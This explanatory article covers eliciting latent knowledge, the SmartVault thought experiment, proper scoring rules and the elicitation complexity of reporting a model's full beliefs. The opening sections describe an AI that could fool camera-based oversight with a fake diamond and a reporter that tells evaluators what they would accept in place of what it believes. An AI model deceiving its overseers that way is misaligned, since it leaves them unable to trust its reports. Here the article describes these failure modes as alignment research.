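# How many reported quantities are needed to extract a model's full latent knowledge

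## What a model knows, what it reports and how a report is scored

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. An AI model may represent facts about the world that the people questioning it cannot observe. Those facts are its latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report them honestly. A related question is how many numbers or bits the model must report before its overseers have everything it believes about a subject. Statisticians and computer scientists have answered several versions of that question, and their answers differ enormously depending on what they count.

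### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building designed to protect a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs them. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for action sequences whose predicted footage would be judged good.

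Some sequences win approval for the wrong reason. Suppose one ends with the diamond gone and a convincing fake on the pedestal. The predicted footage appears to show the diamond, so the human judge is satisfied. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without representing the swap in some way, since the swap explains the picture. The judge sees only the footage, which leaves that information out. More cameras would help for a while, though a system that plans well enough might find a way around those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the model, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To do this, they add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words.

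ELK is the problem of finding a training strategy that produces a capable model that honestly reports its beliefs, including beliefs about things its trainers cannot observe. Trainers can reward only answers they can judge. A model that does well in training might therefore be an honest reporter, which answers with what it believes, or an evaluation simulator, which answers with what the evaluator would judge true.

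A fact can be hidden from one party and plain to another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which states the problem formally, uses "latent" to mean hidden from whoever asks the questions. Sometimes the party answering has better access to the facts. Neptune, for example, was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. In other cases both parties have the same data, but one understands more of it. The paper describes a drone that streams data from its camera and laser range-finder to a human operator. The operator sees every point the laser returns but cannot read shapes and distances from them, while the drone's model can. The SmartVault is more like the drone example than the Neptune one, because the owner can inspect the whole action sequence but cannot follow what it does.

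### Beliefs, reports and losses

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what a model "knows", and give only informal signs for recognising clear cases. But for their main test case, they suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the early footage and the planned actions, the predictor computes a joint probability distribution over all the other variables (where the diamond is, whether the camera works, and so on) and uses it to forecast the later footage. They grant that a real model would be messier, but the simplification is still useful because it provides something definite to count. In this sense, a model's belief is its probability distribution over the possible states of the world, or over the outcomes of some event.

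A report is whatever the model states and is scored on, and it can contain much less information than the model's belief. Suppose a model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2. Asked about the weather, it might list all three probabilities or just say that the sun is shining. Friedl and colleagues count the second answer as honest because it names the value the model thinks most likely, and they choose this standard partly because language models answer that way. But a model that was 99 per cent sure of sunshine would give the same answer, so a listener could not tell which belief the model held.

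A model's best report depends on the loss, a rule that assigns a penalty to a report once the outcome is known. Forecasters call this a scoring rule. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) defines a property as any quantity computed from a distribution, such as its mean, median or variance. In the same paper, a loss elicits a property if, for every belief, the property's value under that belief is the only report that minimises expected loss. A property is elicitable if some loss elicits it.

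A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster believes with probability 0.7 that the diamond is still in the vault. Let the outcome *y* be 1 if it is there and 0 if it is gone, and let the loss be the squared difference between the report *r* and the outcome, (*r* − *y*)². The forecaster expects to pay

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)².

The last term is zero at *r* = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so a report of 0.7 has the lowest average penalty, 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 for an underconfident report of 0.5 or an overconfident report of 0.9, and to 0.30 for a report of certainty (*r* = 1).

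If the loss is instead the absolute difference between report and outcome, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r*, or 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which falls until *r* reaches 1. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Absolute loss is suited to eliciting the median, which for this belief is 1. The choice of loss therefore determines which feature of the same belief the forecaster reports.

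Some losses draw out the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In the modern definition, S(P, Q) stands for the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports the distribution P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no false report does better than the true one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same, so that every false report does worse. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign reversed: their forecaster maximises a score.)

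The logarithmic score is a strictly proper rule that sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the model whose own probabilities for the weather are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an expected penalty of about 0.95 if it reports those figures, and about 1.05 if it sharpens them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Researchers have begun to use such rules with language models, whose reports often fall between a bare assertion and a full distribution. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, consider a model that gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. Their loss subtracts 1 if the answer is right, then adds the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose the model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it names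 the likeliest answer with confidence 0.6, its expected loss is −0.36. If it claims 0.9 for the same answer, the expected loss rises to −0.27, and if it names the second-likeliest answer with an honest 0.3, the expected loss is −0.09. So the loss rewards both the best guess and an accurate statement of how likely that guess is to be right. It does not elicit how the model divides the remaining 0.4 between the other two answers.

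A developer can also tell the model about the loss. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that describes a patient, asks for the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" to a clinical question, and warns that squared error will decide the model's score. The warning is accurate about squared error, but the calculation above applies to a forecaster that tries to minimise its expected loss. The warning may or may not make a language model do that.

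### Three ways to measure a channel

A report's dimension is the number of real numbers it contains, which is one way to measure what passes from a model to its overseers. Frongillo and Kash call the smallest report dimension possible for a given property its elicitation complexity. The theory was developed for statistics and finance, where analysts want to know, for instance, whether any loss function can test a bank's estimates of its risks. Applying it to AI models is partly inference. Friedl and colleagues point out that scoring rules address a forecaster whose goal is already fixed, whereas ELK training shapes the goal and has to produce honesty in situations where no one scores the reports. A scoring rule also needs an outcome to compare with the report, and in the SmartVault the overseers cannot see the outcome.

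Another measure is the number of bits two parties must exchange before they agree. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson studies two people who start from the same prior probabilities, learn different things, and then talk until their estimates of some quantity are close. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that telling each other everything they know might take a prohibitive amount of communication, and that they can come close to agreement much sooner by taking turns announcing their current estimates. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to humans and AI systems.

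A third measure comes from debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read, from the transcript or the original input, to reach the right verdict.

These measures can give wildly different answers because each leaves something out:

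- Report dimension ignores precision. A single real number has endlessly many digits, so one number could in principle encode an entire belief unless the theory restricts which reports it permits.
- The count of bits exchanged ignores whatever the parties know that does not affect their agreement. Two people can settle on a common estimate and still know very different things.
- The count of bits a judge reads ignores everything the debaters write that the judge skips, and the judge comes away with a verdict on one question.

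Conveying a whole belief can take much more information than agreeing on one probability or settling one question. Ten yes-or-no facts about the vault can combine in 1,024 ways, so a full belief about them consists of 1,024 probabilities, the last of which follows from the rest. Under Aaronson's bound, two parties can agree to within 0.1 on the chance that the diamond is safe by exchanging on the order of 100 bits, up to a constant factor, whether each knows ten relevant facts or ten million. If the answer to a question comes from a logical circuit of about a million gates, the debate method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets a judge settle it by reading 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

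### What "full" knowledge includes

Counting the quantities in a full report requires first fixing a list of variables. Full latent knowledge then means the model's whole belief about those variables, including how they depend on one another.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) describes an agent that grades work on several points, such as the correctness of a proof and its clarity. The agent holds a joint belief about all the points, but under the scoring rule it reports only its average for each. A SmartVault model might likewise report a 0.7 chance that the diamond is in place and a 0.7 chance that the camera is sound. These two numbers are consistent with different joint beliefs. The model may think there is a 0.7 chance that both are fine and a 0.3 chance that neither is. Or it may think the two are independent, in which case the chance that both are fine is only 0.49. If an overseer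 then confirmed that the camera was sound, the chance that the diamond is in place would rise to 1 under the first belief and stay at 0.7 under the second.

Fixing the list also excludes some things, above all concepts the questioner lacks. In one of ARC's examples, a human thinks of the diamond's location as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" or "Out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space. The human's variable is a simple function of the predictor's variables, so the model can report a full belief over the human's list, but that belief is coarser than what the model represents. Christiano and colleagues imagine a worse mismatch, in which people who blame influenza on miasma question a model that represents viruses. It is unclear what a correct answer about miasma would be, and a complete set of such answers would not contain the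 idea of a virus.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepted this limit on purpose. It describes its goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, those with an unambiguous right answer, and Christiano and colleagues think that may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. A full belief over a fixed list of variables is in one respect more than ELK demands, since it includes every probability and every dependence between variables. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers share one set of variables, and they set aside questions about causal structure, such as which variable influences which. A joint distribution does not settle those questions either, because it can show that two things tend to go together without showing which causes the other.

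This also assumes that a model has a definite belief. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of belief is generally accepted, and they represent a model's beliefs as a causal model of the world without claiming that the model has a mind. Overseers also cannot yet check a report against the belief independently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors for language models in *Did you lie?* and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

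## The smallest number of reported quantities

Suppose, for the purpose of counting, that a model has a definite belief and always gives the report with the lowest expected loss. An overseer who wants the mean of that belief can ask for it and apply squared loss. No loss elicits the variance, which measures how far the belief spreads around its mean, so the overseer has to ask for other quantities and calculate the variance from them. In *Open Problem*, Frongillo, Kash and Becker (2016) asked more generally how many numbers a learning system must predict before someone can compute a given statistic from them.

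### Beliefs that share a report

Kent Osband described the main obstacle in a 1985 doctoral thesis. If two beliefs have the same correct report, then every mixture of them must have that report too. (A mixture of two beliefs is a weighted average of the probabilities they give to each outcome.) The beliefs that share a report therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its members.

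To prove this, let *p* and *q* be two beliefs that have the same unique best report *r* under some loss. Any other report *s* has a higher expected loss than *r* under both beliefs. Suppose a mixture of the beliefs puts weight λ on *p* and 1 − λ on *q*. Because expected loss is an average over outcomes, a report's expected loss under the mixture is λ times its expected loss under *p* plus (1 − λ) times its expected loss under *q*. So *s* also has a higher expected loss than *r* under the mixture, which makes *r* the unique best report for the mixture.

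Variance fails this test. Suppose a quantity can be only −1 or +1. A forecaster who is certain of either value has a variance of 0, while one who thinks them equally likely has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a loss to elicit variance from the certain forecasters, it would have to be lower for a report of 0 than for a report of 1, whether the outcome is −1 or +1. The undecided forecaster would then also expect a lower loss from reporting 0 than from reporting the correct variance of 1.

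Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, works through the general case. If two beliefs have the same variance *v* but different means *a* and *b*, their mixture has variance

*v* + λ(1 − λ)(*a* − *b*)².

The extra term disappears only when the means agree. In the example above it is ¼ × 2² = 1.

Passing Osband's test does not guarantee that a suitable loss exists. The most likely value passes, because if two beliefs share a most likely value, any mixture of them has it too. But no loss elicits the most likely value of a quantity that can be any real number, a result that Frongillo and Waggoner (2024) credit to Heinrich in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*.

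The proof also assumes that the loss compares each report with a single outcome. With two independent draws from the same distribution, the variance can be elicited as a single number. Half the squared difference between the draws has an expected value equal to the variance, so it is enough to score the report against this quantity with squared loss. (For the undecided forecaster, half the squared difference is 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages to 1.) This helps with something like sensor noise, which an overseer can sample repeatedly, but not with a question about one diamond on one night.

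### From the report to the target

With one outcome per report, an overseer can still get the variance by asking for two numbers: the mean *m* and the second moment *s*, which is the expected value of the outcome's square. A suitable loss is

(*m* − *y*)² + (*s* − *y*²)².

Each term is an ordinary squared loss, so the best *m* is the expected value of *y* and the best *s* is the expected value of *y*². The variance is then *s* − *m*². In the example, the forecaster who is certain of −1 reports (−1, 1), the one who is certain of +1 reports (1, 1), and the undecided one reports (0, 1). From these reports, the overseer computes the correct variances of 0, 0 and 1. The two certain forecasters now give different reports, so Osband's condition no longer requires the undecided one's report to match theirs.

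The overseer could also ask for the mean and the variance *v* together, by putting *v* + *m*² in place of *s* in the loss. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) describes the variance as "jointly elicitable" because the mean and variance determine the two moments, and vice versa. Not every plausible loss works, though. The loss ((*m* − *y*)² − *v*)², which checks the reported variance against the squared distance from the reported mean, fails because wrong reports can also minimize it. If a forecaster is certain that *y* is 1, reporting a mean of 1 and a variance of 0 gives a loss of zero, but so does reporting a mean of 5 and a variance of 16.

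Elicitation complexity generalises this two-step method. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the idea in 2008, and Frongillo and Kash gave it a more flexible definition. Write Γ for the property the overseer wants, and C for a class of permitted reports. Then Γ is *k*-elicitable with respect to C if two things exist:

- an intermediate report, written Γ̂, that assigns *k* real numbers to every belief, belongs to C, and is elicited by some loss;
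- a link *f*, a function that turns those numbers into the target, so that Γ(*p*) = *f*(Γ̂(*p*)) for every belief *p*.

The elicitation complexity of Γ with respect to C is the smallest *k* for which this is possible. It can be infinite, and it is undefined if C contains no suitable report. For the variance, Γ̂ is the pair of moments and *f*(*m*, *s*) = *s* − *m*², so the complexity is at most 2.

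The loss applies only to the intermediate report. The link is a calculation done afterwards, and the definition doesn't limit how complicated it can be. The answer also depends on which beliefs are possible. If the overseer already knew that the mean was zero, the variance would equal the second moment and one number would be enough.

### A property that fails the test but costs one number

The fact that no loss elicits the variance directly does not prove that the variance requires two reported numbers, because the squared mean is not directly elicitable either and requires only one. Suppose the outcome is −1, 0 or 1. Certainty of −1 and certainty of +1 both have a squared mean of 1, but their even mixture has a mean of 0, and so a squared mean of 0. By Osband's condition, no loss elicits the squared mean directly. But the overseer can ask for the mean, which is elicitable, and square it,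 so the squared mean has complexity 1. The beliefs with a given positive squared mean form two separate line segments, one for the positive mean and one for the negative, and the link, which here is squaring, maps both to the same value.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, suggest a different count, the "elicitability order", which is the smallest *k* for which the target is itself one of the numbers in an elicitable report of *k* numbers. By that measure the squared mean needs 2 numbers, since the model has to state both the mean and its square. The variance also needs 2. Frongillo and Kash prefer to allow any link, because a simple calculation done once afterwards adds nothing to what the system has to predict. That also seems the better choice for an overseer, who can square a number without the model's help.

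So a single number, perhaps a very odd one, might still determine the variance. Such a number does exist unless the definition restricts which reports count.

### Packing a belief into one number

A single real number can encode several others in its digits. Suppose a model gives sunshine a probability of 0.613 and rain a probability of 0.248, which leaves 0.139 for fog. Alternating the digits of the first two probabilities gives 0.621438. Anyone who knows the code can separate the digits and recover all three probabilities.

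A loss can elicit this number by decoding it into a distribution and applying a strictly proper score, such as the logarithmic score. The true distribution is the unique best one to report, and each distribution has its own code, so the true code is the unique best number to report. (Some numbers have two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, so the code must specify which one to use.) The link decodes the number and computes whatever the overseer wants. If reports are unrestricted, the variance therefore has complexity 1, as does essentially every other property.

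Frongillo and Kash give a version for outcomes that can be any real number. The probabilities that the outcome falls at or below each rational number determine the distribution. These probabilities form a countably infinite list, and by a standard result in set theory, a single real number can encode a countable list of real numbers.

The trick works only because the definition treats a real number as one unit however many digits it has. A model with a full belief about ten yes-or-no facts has 1,023 free probabilities. Packing them into one number at three digits each makes that number 3,069 digits long, so the message is no shorter. This is one reason communication theorists count bits instead.

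The packed number can also jump when the belief barely changes. If sunshine has a probability of 0.5 and rain 0.3, the report is 0.53. If the probability of sunshine falls by one millionth, to 0.499999, the report drops to about 0.439. A report with so many jumps would probably be very hard for a neural network to learn, though this is an inference from the shape of the code, not an experimental finding.

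### Which reports to permit

Frongillo and Kash use four classes of permitted reports. From the narrowest to the widest, they are:

- **Linear:** each number is the expected value of some fixed function of the outcome, as the mean and second moment are.
- **Strongly convex:** some smooth loss elicits the report, and for every outcome that loss curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic.
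- **Strictly convex:** the same, except that the loss need only curve upwards, with no minimum rate.
- **Identifiable:** the correct report is the one that makes certain expected values equal zero.

The first three also require the reported values to stay within fixed bounds.

Identifiability needs a more exact definition. A report of *k* numbers is identifiable if there is a function *V*(*r*, *y*), which itself returns *k* numbers, whose expected values are all zero when *r* is the correct report for a belief and not otherwise. For the mean, *V*(*r*, *y*) = *y* − *r* will do. For the forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 to the diamond's still being in the vault (*y* = 1), the expected value of *V* is

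0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3(0 − *r*) = 0.7 − *r*,

which is zero only when *r* is 0.7.

Each class lies inside the next. Squared loss is strongly convex and elicits any set of expected values, so linear reports belong to the strongly convex class. Every strongly convex loss is also strictly convex. When a loss is smooth and strictly convex, the slope of its expected value is zero only at the minimum, so the slope of the loss can serve as *V*. (For squared loss the slope is 2(*r* − *y*), which is −2 times the *V* for the mean.) The last two classes differ. When a belief has a single median, the median is identifiable because it is the point with half the probability at or below it, but no strictly convex loss elicits it.

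Widening the class gives an overseer more reports to choose from, so a property's complexity can only stay the same or fall. The most informative bounds are therefore lower bounds for identifiable reports and upper bounds for linear reports, since each also holds for the other three classes.

Identifiability rules out packing, as the case of three outcomes shows. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the possible beliefs form a triangle. Once *r* is fixed, the expected value of *V* is a linear function of the probabilities, so a report of one number gives one linear equation. If a belief inside the triangle satisfies that equation, so does every belief on some line segment through it, and all of those beliefs share a report. The packed number gives every belief a different report, so it cannot be identifiable. For the ten yes-or-no facts, isolating a single belief that gives every outcome a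 positive probability takes 1,023 equations, and therefore a report of 1,023 numbers.

The same triangle shows that reporting the variance takes two numbers. Suppose that one elicitable and identifiable number determined the variance of a quantity that can be −1, 0 or 1. Two beliefs with the same report would have the same variance, and by Osband's condition their mixtures would share that report and that variance. But mixing two beliefs of equal variance raises the variance unless their means also agree, so the report would determine the mean as well. (*An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (Jia, 2026) uses the same observation to prove a more general result about higher moments.) With three outcomes, the mean and variance fix the entire belief, because the mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, and the second moment is their sum. Every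 belief would therefore need its own report, but one equation cannot single out every belief in the triangle.

Frongillo and Kash use a general theorem about the minimum expected loss to get the same answer for much larger sets of beliefs. Two linear reports are enough and one identifiable report is not, so the variance has complexity exactly 2 in all four classes.

### Other restrictions and other counts

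Other classes are also reasonable. Jia explains that Lambert, Pennock and Shoham required every number in the intermediate report to be continuous and elicitable on its own. This restriction can greatly increase how many numbers are needed. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and the overseer wants to know how much probability the model gives to its most likely answer. The 2008 restriction requires nine numbers, as many as the full distribution. Frongillo and Kash show that two are enough if the report may consist of the most likely answer and its probability, which requires a slightly wider version of the identifiable class. The 2008 restriction excludes this pair because the probability is not elicitable without the answer. The loss that Kong and colleagues use for language models elicits the same pair.

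In *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) prevent the jumps in a packed number by permitting only Lipschitz reports, which can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the belief. This rules out packing because a Lipschitz report is continuous, and no continuous function maps all the points of a triangle to different points on a line.

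Finocchiaro and colleagues study calibration, which is whether outcomes match a model's predictions on average. Evaluators usually test this by sorting predictions into bins, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the report dimension. With ten bins for each number, a report of three numbers needs a thousand bins. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that one Lipschitz number is enough for certain choices among ordered answers, such as low, medium and high. The boundaries between neighbouring answers must be flat and must not meet. The model then reports a position on a scale, and the link converts that position into an answer.

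Another natural candidate is the class of reports that a convex loss can elicit, whether or not the loss is smooth. This class is attractive for machine learning because convex losses are generally easier to minimise. But some of these reports are not identifiable, so the lower bounds above do not apply to the class, and Frongillo and Kash leave it as an open problem.

### Asking for several properties at once

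An overseer will usually want more than one property, and eliciting them together can take fewer reported quantities than eliciting each separately. Frongillo and Kash show that elicitation complexity is subadditive, meaning that a set of properties requires no more reported quantities than its members would require separately in total. The overseer can always elicit the set with that total by combining the separate reports and adding their losses. The set also requires at least as many quantities as the member that requires the most, because a report that determines every property in the set determines that one.

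The squared mean, the second moment and the variance have complexities of 1, 1 and 2. Their joint complexity is 2, not 4, because a link can compute all three from the mean and second moment. Frongillo and Kash say that one property refines another if a link can compute the second from the first. The mean and second moment together refine the variance, for example, but neither does so alone. Once the overseer has a property, it needs no further reports to compute anything that property refines. A property's complexity is also at least as high as that of anything it refines.

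The elicitation complexities of elicitable, identifiable properties add when the properties are independent and balanced. Both conditions depend on a property's identification complexity, which is the smallest number of entries in an identifiable report that determines the property, whether or not any loss elicits that report. Two properties are independent if the identification complexity of the pair is the sum of their separate ones. A property is balanced if its identification complexity equals the number of values it contains. The mean and second moment meet these conditions, so eliciting both takes two reported quantities. The variance is not balanced, since it is one number with an identification complexity of 2. This is why the mean and variance can be elicited together with two reported quantities, although their separate elicitation complexities sum to 3. The elicitation complexities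 of distinct quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile, also add, provided the set of possible beliefs is rich enough.

Probabilities follow a simpler rule because they are expected values. The probability of an event is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The smallest number of reported quantities needed for a list of expected values is the dimension of the set of values the list can take, so an entry doesn't increase this number if it can be calculated from the others with a fixed linear formula.

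In the SmartVault, two numbers are needed to report the probability that the diamond is in place and the probability that the camera is sound, since neither determines the other. The probability that both are fine requires a third, because two models may each give 0.7 for the diamond and 0.7 for the camera, while the first gives 0.7 for both being fine and the second gives 0.49. The probability that exactly one is fine doesn't need to be reported, because it equals the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third. It is 0 for the first model and 0.42 for the second.

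## Reporting the whole belief

If an event has *N* possible outcomes and the model may hold any belief about them, reporting the whole belief takes *N* − 1 numbers. If the outcome can be any real number and the set of possible beliefs is rich enough, no finite list of numbers is sufficient. Frongillo and Kash prove both results for all four of their classes of permitted reports.

For *N* outcomes, *N* − 1 numbers are enough, since the overseer can get the last probability by subtracting the others from 1. Fewer are not enough, for the same reason that one identifiable number cannot single out every belief about three outcomes. A report of *k* numbers gives only *k* linear equations, and if *k* is less than *N* − 1, a line of beliefs fits the same report.

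No other property requires more reported quantities than the whole distribution does. Finocchiaro and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the form of the logarithmic score that developers use to train classifiers, elicits the whole distribution, and a link can compute any other property from it.

Suppose the outcome is the temperature in the vault, which can be any real number. An overseer could divide the scale into *k* + 1 intervals and ask for the probability of each, which takes *k* numbers if those probabilities can vary freely. The whole belief determines these probabilities, so reporting it takes at least *k* numbers. Because this holds for every *k*, no finite report is long enough. An infinite list can be enough, such as one giving the probability that the temperature is at or below each rational number. Frongillo and Kash shrink each successive entry by half so that the total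 squared loss stays finite.

### Twenty facts

*n* yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ joint outcomes. Twenty facts about the vault can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a full report gives the probability of all but one of these combinations, since the probabilities sum to 1. That is 1,048,575 numbers, and each further fact roughly doubles the length. Reporting only the separate probability of each fact would take 20 numbers.

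The rest of the report describes how the facts depend on one another. One way to write the full report is to state, for every possible group of facts, the probability that all the facts in the group are true. There are 20 groups of one, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and so on, up to the single group of 20. These 1,048,575 probabilities determine the joint distribution.

With two facts, the full report has three numbers. The two beliefs that give the diamond and the camera 0.7 each look like this when written out in full:

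| Joint outcome | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Diamond present, camera broken | 0.21 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 0.21 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera broken | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The probability that both are fine could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.7, finding the camera broken would prove that the diamond was gone, whereas at 0.4 it would prove that the diamond was safe.

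### Beliefs with structure

A model can also report its belief one fact at a time. It gives one probability for the first fact, two for the second (one for each answer to the first), four for the third, and so on up to 524,288 for the twentieth. The total is again 1,048,575, but it is much smaller if most facts depend directly on only a few others, as in a sparse Bayes net.

Suppose the power supply is the only direct cause of the other 19 facts, which concern cameras, locks and alarms. Once the overseer knows whether the power is on, learning one of these facts doesn't change the probability of another. The model needs to report one probability for the power and two for each other fact, one with the power on and one with it off, for a total of 1 + 2 × 19 = 39 numbers. The probability of any joint outcome is then a product of 20 factors, each of which is one of these numbers or 1 minus it.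 If each fact depended directly on up to two earlier ones, 75 numbers would be enough.

The logarithmic score suits such a report because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Cowell (2013), in *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection*, explains that the score of a Bayes net splits into one term for each fact, provided that the scorer sees every fact. Suppose the model gives a 0.9 chance that the power is on, and gives a camera a 0.95 chance of working with power and 0.1 without. If the power is on and the camera works, the loss is the sum of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 and −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051. The 0.1 would affect the loss only if the power were off. Expected loss is lowest when each reported number is the model's own conditional probability.

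The one exception is when the model is certain that the power is on. The 19 probabilities for a power cut then never affect its expected loss, so it could report anything for them. The joint distribution doesn't depend on them either. An overseer who wants a unique best report can instead ask for 39 ordinary probabilities: that the power is on, that each other fact is true, and that each other fact is true and the power is on. Squared loss elicits all of them.

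### When the structure is wrong

The model's belief may not fit the structure that the overseer has assumed. Cowell notes that under the logarithmic score, the best report then keeps the true conditional probabilities that the structure can represent and drops every other dependence. Suppose the report format treats the diamond and the camera as independent, but the model's belief makes them perfectly correlated, with a 0.7 chance that both are fine. The best report is then 0.7 for each, and the overseer multiplies these to get a 0.49 chance that both are fine.

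The missing dependence also raises the model's expected loss from 0.61 to 1.22. Cowell gives a formula that divides such an increase among the facts, according to how much the ignored facts would have helped predict each one. If the diamond comes first in the list, the whole increase comes from the camera, because the model believes that the fact about the camera could be inferred with certainty from the fact about the diamond.

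The best report can also depend on the loss. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, observe that all strictly proper losses have the same best report if the true belief fits the assumed family, but can have different ones if it doesn't. For example, suppose the overseer scores the diamond and the camera with squared loss summed over the four joint outcomes. The best report that treats them as independent then gives each a probability of about 0.87. The overseer would get even the separate probabilities wrong, although the model had only minimised its expected loss.

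Hu and Kash studied losses that sum several parts, such as one for the mean and one for the second moment, and varied the weight on each part. In their simulations, the estimate of the target property moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased. The most accurate estimate often came from giving one part zero weight.

### Why structure does not contradict the lower bound

A report of 39 numbers is consistent with the proof that 20 facts need 1,048,575, because that proof applies when every belief is possible. The general theory assumes at least that the set of possible beliefs is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Structured families are not convex. For example, a model that is certain the diamond and camera are both fine treats them as independent, since neither fact could teach it anything about the other. So does a model that is certain neither is fine.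 But mixing these two beliefs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the perfectly correlated belief in the table.

The same thing happens with 20 facts. A belief that is certain of one of the 1,048,576 joint outcomes treats the facts as independent, and every belief is a mixture of such beliefs. Allowing all mixtures of beliefs that treat the facts as independent therefore allows every belief, and the number of quantities needed goes back up to 1,048,575. Similarly, the mean and variance determine a single bell curve, but no finite number of quantities is enough to determine every finite mixture of bell curves.

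A mixture with few components takes fewer numbers to report than the full joint distribution. *Discrete Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Montúfar and Morton, 2013) reports that a mixture of *k* components, each treating *n* yes-or-no facts as independent, usually has *nk* + *k* − 1 free parameters, up to a maximum of 2ⁿ − 1. The model gives *n* probabilities for each component and *k* − 1 weights, so a mixture of two components for 20 facts takes 41 numbers. But the paper also reports that covering every belief takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ components. For 20 facts, that is 524,288 components and 11,010,047 probabilities and weights, more than ten times as many numbers as listing the joint probabilities directly.

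So assuming that the facts have a common cause reduces how many numbers an overseer needs only when the cause can take few values. *Tensors, Learning, and 'Kolmogorov Extension' for Finite-alphabet Random Vectors* (2017) shows that one hidden cause can account for any joint distribution over finitely many outcomes if it can take enough values. Mixtures are also quite ordinary beliefs, since a model that is unsure which of two accounts of the vault is right holds a mixture of the two.

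In an appendix, Frongillo and Kash consider what happens without convexity. Their upper bounds still hold, so 39 numbers are enough for the power-supply example. Their lower bounds need more care, because one linear equation can sometimes single out a belief from a curved family, just as a plane can touch a sphere at a single point. If all beliefs were possible, it would take several equations. On such a curved family, identifiability no longer rules out packing several numbers into one. A continuity requirement would still rule it out, because no continuous function can turn the 39-dimensional family into 38 numbers without giving two beliefs the same report.

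### Whether trained models have structured beliefs

Some small neural networks represent the world in separate parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking the processes separately takes two numbers each, or ten in all, while a general joint belief takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The networks saw a single token at each step, with nothing to indicate that it combined five outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the networks' internal activity. A full joint representation would have needed 135 by the same measure.

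Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens are genuine has to mix the two possibilities, which makes the processes dependent. With a fifth of the tokens randomised, the networks still settled close to the ten-dimensional form, though they lost some accuracy by doing so. With more noise, they used about ten dimensions early in training and more later. A model's belief may therefore be simpler than the evidence warrants, and a complete report of that belief would be too simple as well.

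Structure can also disappear when someone describes the world more coarsely. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied agents that respond to each other's actions. For two agents with three internal states each, where one agent has three possible actions, a joint belief takes 26 dimensions and separate beliefs take 10. But merging the observed actions into broader categories can break the separation and require the network to use more dimensions. By analogy, an overseer who asks about broader categories may not get a shorter full report, though the study measured the networks' internal activity rather than reports.

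### Many small questions

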